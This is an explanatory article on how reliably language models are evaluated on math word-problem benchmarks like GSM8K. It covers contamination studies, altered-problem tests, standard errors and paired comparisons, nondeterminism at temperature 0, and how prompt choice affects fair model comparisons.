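Tests with people suggest that GSM1k and GSM8K are alike. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

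The table shows results with the standard prompt. The researchers tested the commercial models between April and July 2024.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | −0.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | −0.9 points |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 points |
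| Xwin-Math 13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | −6.4 points |
| Xwin-Math 70B | 80.6% | 77.2% | −3.4 points |

OpenAI's models did about equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k, which is good evidence that memorized test problems did not inflate their GSM8K scores much. The comparison does not show how much GPT-4 gained from the GSM8K training problems, because GSM1k imitates GSM8K and practice on one should help with the other.

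The models trained for mathematics lost between 3 and 7 points, but they still solved most of the new problems. Their training had given them real skill, though their benchmark scores overstated it. Some general models also scored lower, including Microsoft's small Phi-2, which fell from 56.6% to 50.4%.

To look for signs of contamination, the researchers then calculated the average log probability per character that each open model gave to the GSM8K test problems, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, but the correlation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36).

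Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because there are two exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the test problems a relatively low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A model can also overfit a benchmark if its developers collect training problems similar to those in the benchmark, or save several versions during training and release the one with the best benchmark score.

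### MetaMath on training and test problems

A model can be far more accurate on the problems it was trained on than on new ones. Zhang, Joe-Wong and colleagues measured both accuracies on GSM8K, using a short instruction without worked examples.

| Model | Training problems | Test problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 7B | 92.48% | 66.19% | 26.3 points |
| MetaMath 13B | 92.81% | 70.43% | 22.4 points |
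| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.60% | 73.62% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-4 | 84.33% | 83.17% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.18% | 88.48% | −0.3 points |

The smaller MetaMath model beat GPT-4 by 8 points on the training problems but lost to it by 17 on the test problems. MetaMath's developers openly trained it on the training problems and reported its score on the test set, so the large gap is no sign of cheating. The gap shows that comparing the models on the training problems is misleading.

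*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an accuracy of 92.4% for the 7B model and 93.0% for the 13B model on GSM8K problems. The study probably drew these problems from the training set, because both figures are more than 20 points above the models' usual test scores and almost equal to their accuracy on the training problems. On MathQA, another collection of word problems, the 7B model scored only 27.6%, while Google's Gemini Pro, a general model, scored 59.8%. The 7B model's low score suggests narrow fitting to GSM8K but doesn't prove it, because the two benchmarks differ in several ways.

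### Changed numbers, extra details and longer stories

Researchers can also test for narrow fitting by altering existing problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a separate set called GSM-NoOp, they added a detail that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. All the prompts contained eight worked examples. They tested GPT-4o, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

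| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops in the third column. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the altered versions. They also conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

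The evidence that changing names and numbers lowers scores is weak for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o did equally well on the original and altered problems, and o1-mini did better on the altered ones. The original score comes from only 100 problems, so it could be three problems higher or lower by chance, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistical test treated it as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. The results from the 21 models are also not independent, because all of them answered the same 100 original problems. The altered problems have slightly larger numbers too, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models could add numbers of that size almost perfectly.

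The drops from irrelevant details are far too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This mistake shows a weakness but isn't evidence of contamination, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could also make it. The kind of detail also matters. In June 2023, Wei, Luan and colleagues found that GPT-4 remained accurate when they added irrelevant numbers to primary school problems, while ChatGPT did not.

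When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems altered to include one extra condition, the model became slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two extra conditions.

Trained models do not always lose much more accuracy than prompted ones when problems are made longer. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to lengthen the stories in GSM8K's test problems in four rounds, from 77 tokens to 386 on average, without changing the answers. Four commercial models with zero-shot prompts lost an average of 15.3 points from the original to the longest versions. Open models that the researchers had fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions, mostly written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, lost 17.4 points. Faulty rewriting may have caused some of both losses, since people judged only 94.5% of a sample of the longer problems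 acceptable.

### Contamination after further training

None of these studies could control what data the commercial models had been trained on. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) deliberately added test problems to the training data. They took four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and continued pre-training two versions of each on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they mixed five copies of the GSM8K test set into the first 2 billion tokens, and for the other they left the test set out.

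The contaminated model's score rose sharply at first, but by the end of pre-training its advantage over the clean copy was close to zero. The researchers then trained both copies further on the GSM8K training set, which contained no test problems, and the advantage returned. After either fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning, the advantage was more than 2 points in nearly every case and as much as 4 points for the smallest model.

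After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage on GSM8K but not on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that the researchers had not leaked. Their GSM8K scores therefore overstated their skill. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSM-Plus, which suggests that they had learned something more general from the leaked problems.

The individual differences are uncertain. For a model with an accuracy near 50%, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 3.8 points either way, not counting variation between training runs. The main evidence is that most of the models showed the same pattern. The leaked problems had the same format as the test prompt, which may have made them easier to exploit than a typical leak.

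The experiment still suggests that comparing scores only after pre-training can miss contamination, because a leak can seem harmless at that stage and then raise the score of the finished chat model. OpenAI searched GPT-4's pre-training data directly for the test problems, which avoids this error as long as the search finds them. The largest model in the experiment had 4 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a model of GPT-4's size.

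## Error bars and the design of a fair comparison

GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. On a test with only 30 problems, the same score would have a margin of almost 10 points. These margins account for chance variation in which problems are on the test and how the model answers them, but not for the choice of prompt. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt changed GPT-4's score by 9.8 points.

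### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible problems. The score is then an estimate of the share p that the model would solve in the whole set. A single problem scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent problems divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p:

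SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For GPT-4 on GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,319), or about 0.75 percentage points. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from about 90.5% to 93.5%. The table gives the margin on either side for tests of different sizes.

| Test | Problems | Margin at 92% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
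|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.7 points | 17.9 points |

A model that solves 15 of 30 AIME problems could have a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%. With so few problems, the formula is also inaccurate for scores near 0% or 100%. For a score of 92%, it gives an upper limit above 100%.

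Ball and colleagues point out that this margin is only a lower bound if anything other than the choice of problems affects the score. In their counting test with lists of 20 items, the margin was 4.4 points, but moving the question changed GPT-4's accuracy by 28 points.

### Comparing two models

Both scores in a comparison have error, so their difference is less certain than either score. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The table applies this formula to the GSM8K scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo under two prompts, from the discussion of worked examples.

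| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-turbo | Gap | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 83.17% | 88.48% | 5.3 points | 1.35 points | 3.9 |
| Eight worked examples | 92.95% | 92.34% | 0.6 points | 1.02 points | 0.6 |

Chance would almost never produce a gap of 3.9 standard errors between two equally good models, but it would often produce one of 0.6. GPT-4-turbo was therefore the better model with the short instruction, but the scores with worked examples do not show which was better.

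Like Renze and Guven's temperature test, this calculation doesn't account for both sets of answers being to the same problems. Miller recommends subtracting the scores problem by problem and calculating the standard error of those differences.

When each answer is simply right or wrong, only the problems on which the models disagree affect the result. Let b be the number that only the first model solved and c the number that only the second solved. The gap in standard errors is then approximately

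(b − c) / √(b + c).

McNemar's test compares two models using only the problems that exactly one of them solved. With the short instruction, GPT-4-turbo solved 70 more problems than GPT-4. If the two models' errors were unrelated, GPT-4-turbo alone would have solved about 196 problems and GPT-4 alone about 126, making the gap 70 / √322 ≈ 3.9 standard errors, as before. If they instead made many of the same errors, those numbers might be 110 and 40, and the same 70-problem gap would be 70 / √150 ≈ 5.7 standard errors.

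A paired comparison requires nothing extra if researchers keep the result for each problem. Two average scores from different papers are not enough, because they do not show which problems each model solved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang that found pairing can make a test several times more powerful.

The standard error also needs correcting when problems are related. MGSM's 2,500 problems are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that solves one in French will probably solve it in German. Miller measured a standard error of 0.86 points for Anthropic's models when he treated the 2,500 as independent, and 1.62 points when he grouped the translations. The same correction applies to rewordings of a problem and to repeated answers, so ten answers to each of 30 AIME problems don't count as answers to 300 independent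 problems.

### More problems or more answers

Before running a test, researchers can calculate how small a difference it could reliably detect. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference is 2.6 points on GSM8K and 17 points on a 30-problem test.

Drawing several answers to each problem also makes a comparison more precise, up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the randomness in which problems are on the test. In Miller's example with 198 questions, drawing ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and further draws would add little.

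Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove this luck, even though it takes less computation than averaging repeated answers. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 varies evenly from 0 on the hardest question to 1 on the easiest. The score for one answer to a random question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from chance in the answer. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets the same half of the questions right. The variance is still 1/4, but it now comes entirely from differences between questions, so averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it, whereas at temperature 1 averaging could remove up to two thirds of it.

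Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances in this example ran from 1/3 to 1, expected accuracy would be 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Miller therefore recommends testing a model at the temperature of interest and drawing more answers. Renze and Guven instead recommend temperature 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce, though even then they are often not reproducible.

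### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of numbers with this kind of rounding before it chooses each token.

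The order can change because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many others are using the service at that moment. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel computations on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab objects that a GPU normally gives exactly the same result when it repeats a calculation.

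A later experiment supports the batching explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through small models twice by itself and then in a batch. The two unbatched runs always agreed. With one Qwen model, batching changed the most likely token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two tokens had almost the same score.

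At a rate of 0.19% per token, a 200-token solution has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one such change, and every later token may then differ. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a model on GSM8K with batch sizes of 1 and 32, and 53.8% of its answers differed in at least one place.

The outputs of large models also vary at temperature 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

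Differently worded responses can still reach the same answer, so accuracy usually varies less than the text. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 points between the best and worst runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, with five examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same answer in all ten runs on 89 questions, but GPT-4o did so on only 50. GPT-4o got 88 questions right at least once and 44 right every time.

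GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more accurate at mathematics, with a median accuracy of 69% compared with 38%. Atil and colleagues found that longer answers varied more, and GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its whole text exactly on 76 questions, which suggests that it wrote very little.

To measure the effect of hardware, Yuan, Li and colleagues ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 1.04 points on MATH-500. The AIME figure is about the largest that would be expected if the answers were random and independent. Those runs used BF16, a common number format that keeps two or three significant digits. With FP32, which keeps about seven, the standard deviations fell to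 0 on AIME 2024 and 0.12 points on MATH-500.

GSM8K scores seem to vary by up to a few points. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.8% of results changed between runs with the same prompt on a busy server, but many changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 64.3%. When Faghih, Cheng and colleagues repeated greedy runs on reworded GSM8K problems in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), between 1.2% and 2.3% of results changed, about equally in both directions. Variation of this size cannot explain the 19-point difference between the two GPT-3.5 scores of 57.1% and 76.0%, but it could reverse the order of two models that are a point apart.

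Researchers who run a model themselves can avoid most of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the best version of its repeatable software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models.

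Users of commercial services have less control. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that Google describes its models' outputs as mostly deterministic and that OpenAI recommends setting a seed to reduce the variation. For these users, the most practical remedy is to repeat the test and report how much the score changes.

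### What counts as a fair comparison

A fair comparison also requires choosing a prompt for each model, and error bars don't help with that choice. The simplest rule is to use the same prompt for every model. Anyone can then repeat the test on a new model, and a difference between two snapshots of the same model cannot come from a change of prompt. But a prompt can suit one model better than another. DeepSeekMath-7B scored 18.7% with one shared prompt and 76.0% with another, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's score hardly changed.

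In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of instructions affects scores, using 20 models and 39 tasks, mostly in language and logic. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked which of two words was longer, putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. On another task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with an equivalent one. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that results from a single instruction reveal very little about how models compare.

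In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid marking causes much of this apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 28 points when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when another language model judged the written answers. On MATH, marking by a program that recognized equivalent expressions was enough to keep the models' rankings consistent across prompts, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 means identical rankings).

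These results suggest that a shared prompt is safer for mathematics if the marking is good. But seven models of very different strength can keep the same order even if their scores move by several points, so a high correlation is weak evidence about how two models of similar strength compare. Results on individual problems also changed more than the rankings. When people marked GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 MATH problems, only 68% of the problems had the same result under all 12 prompts.

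Leaderboards that use one style of prompt for all models can still disagree. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) used examples with written reasoning, and it describes the tests in HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) as mostly asking for the answer alone. On GSM8K, that choice can change a score by 30 points or more, as it did for text-davinci-002.

Chain-of-Thought Hub copied published scores where they existed and ran its own tests for the rest, so it did not apply its own prompts to every model. Its GSM8K column combines OpenAI's 92.0% for GPT-4 with the 74.9% that Fu and colleagues measured for gpt-3.5-turbo. The gap between the two models is 17 points in that column and 35 in OpenAI's report. The column also lists text-davinci-002 at 55.4%, although Wei and colleagues had measured 46.9% with their eight worked examples.

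Another approach is to give each model its best prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this for developers building a particular application, since they can search for a good prompt and then keep it. This approach also avoids penalizing a trained model for an unfamiliar format. But the result depends on how hard someone searched, and researchers may spend more effort on the model they hope will win.

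The best score among several prompts is also partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tries each one on 100 problems. The standard error is 4 points, so if the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 87% on average. Using the same 100 problems for every prompt would reduce this effect but not remove it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the chosen prompt on new problems.

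Averaging over many prompts makes the result depend less on any one wording, and it represents users who phrase their questions differently. Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should report such an average when they release a model. But prompts that no competent user would keep can lower the average. On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best prompt and only 17% on average. The average also depends on which prompts are chosen.

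Models with similar averages can also differ in consistency. Faghih and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on reworded GSM8K problems. The median model scored 93.8% on the original wording but correctly answered every wording of only 77.8% of the problems. Four models with scores within 2.8 points differed by up to 11.1 points on this stricter measure. Across five benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues also examined 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. In about half the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings, while the other was more likely to succeed on all five.

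Testing several wordings does not have to require more answers. Faghih and colleagues found that using two wordings of half the GSM8K problems, which takes as many answers as one normal run, usually gave an average within 5 points of the full result. That is close enough for a general picture, but too imprecise to rank models 2 points apart.

Another standard is to give each model the same amount of computation, which matters most when one model answers several times. On MATH, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a vote over 64 answers matched GPT-4 with a single answer. A user who can pay for 64 answers from the cheaper model might reasonably treat the two as equals, but a researcher comparing their reasoning would give both the same number of answers.

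However, the amount of computation an answer takes is hard to measure, because companies seldom publish it. Prices are public, but they include profit and can change without any change to the model. Token counts are also misleading, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

A trained baseline adds the cost of training, which is spread over more problems the more the model is used. Suppose training costs $500, each answer from the trained model costs $0.001, and each answer from the prompted model costs $0.006. The trained model is cheaper overall only after 100,000 problems. Anyone comparing the two at equal cost therefore has to state how many problems the user expects to solve.

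### Comparing a prompted model with a trained baseline

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a prompted commercial model solves more school word problems than a small model that she has fine-tuned on GSM8K. She wants to compare the two at their best, with one answer per problem. She could proceed as follows:

1. She trains the baseline on 7,000 of the 7,473 training problems and holds back 473. She uses these to choose the prompt for each model, trying the same number of candidates for both, and to decide which saved version of the baseline to test. With 473 problems the standard error is about 1.6 points at 85% accuracy, so she can reject poor prompts but not separate nearly equal ones.
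2. She picks a dated snapshot of the commercial model and records the test dates. For the baseline, she saves the weights and notes the software, hardware and number format. She runs both models on the same day, a precaution that *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses against unannounced changes by a provider.
3. She states the temperature, top-p and length limit, and chooses any adjustable settings on the 473 held-back problems. Some providers do not allow a choice. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this for GPT-5, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting through Amazon's Bedrock service. In that case she reports that the provider controls the setting.
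4. She runs the full test several times, even at temperature 0, and averages the results for each problem. She does not pick the best run.
5. She marks both models with the same program, which accepts equivalent forms of an answer. She then reads a sample of the answers it marked wrong from each model, because a rule can be the same for both and still misread one model's style more often.
6. She discloses that the baseline trained on GSM8K problems, and reports whatever the provider has published about the commercial model's training data. To check for contamination and narrow fitting, she also tests both models on newly written problems.
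7. She compares the models problem by problem, and publishes the prompts, the answers and the marks so that others can repeat the calculation.

Comparing the models problem by problem can change the conclusion. Suppose that, in a single run, the prompted model solves 1,134 of the 1,319 test problems (86.0%) and the baseline solves 1,106 (83.9%). If the researcher treats the scores as independent, the gap is 2.1 points with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.9, so the models could be equally good. But if 90 of the problems were solved only by the prompted model and 62 only by the baseline, the paired interval runs from 0.3 to 4.0. The researcher can then conclude that the prompted model is probably better on problems of this kind, although the advantage may be very small.

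If she ran each model several times, she would replace each right or wrong result with the model's average on that problem and calculate the standard error of the 1,319 differences. The interval would still apply only to the prompts she chose. To make a claim about prompts in general, she would need to test several for each model and report how much the gap changed.

This design is useful for a practical comparison of two complete systems, but it cannot show whether prompting or training is the better method, because the commercial model may be much larger and may have been trained on similar problems. To test that, she would need to compare a prompted copy and a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

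### What test programs and laboratories report

In 2024, Miller found that Inspect, a test framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, had a correct built-in function for standard errors. He also noted that Meta's recent report on Llama 3 included confidence intervals, which such reports usually omit. Those intervals were probably too narrow on reading tests, because Meta treated the questions as independent even though several share one passage.

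Many reports also do not publish their prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues list the reports on GPT-4, PaLM, LLaMA and Gemini among those that do not disclose the instructions used in their tests. They acknowledge that keeping prompts out of future training data is a good reason to withhold them, but doing so prevents other researchers from repeating the tests exactly.

*evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, reports that most published evaluations still lack error bars. It notes that general statistics packages cannot directly read results from HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, two widely used test programs. Even published error bars may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical test programs report standard errors 40% to 60% below their true size.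 A gap of 1.5 points with a true standard error of 1 point would then appear to be at least 2.5 standard errors, so a result that could easily be chance would look significant.
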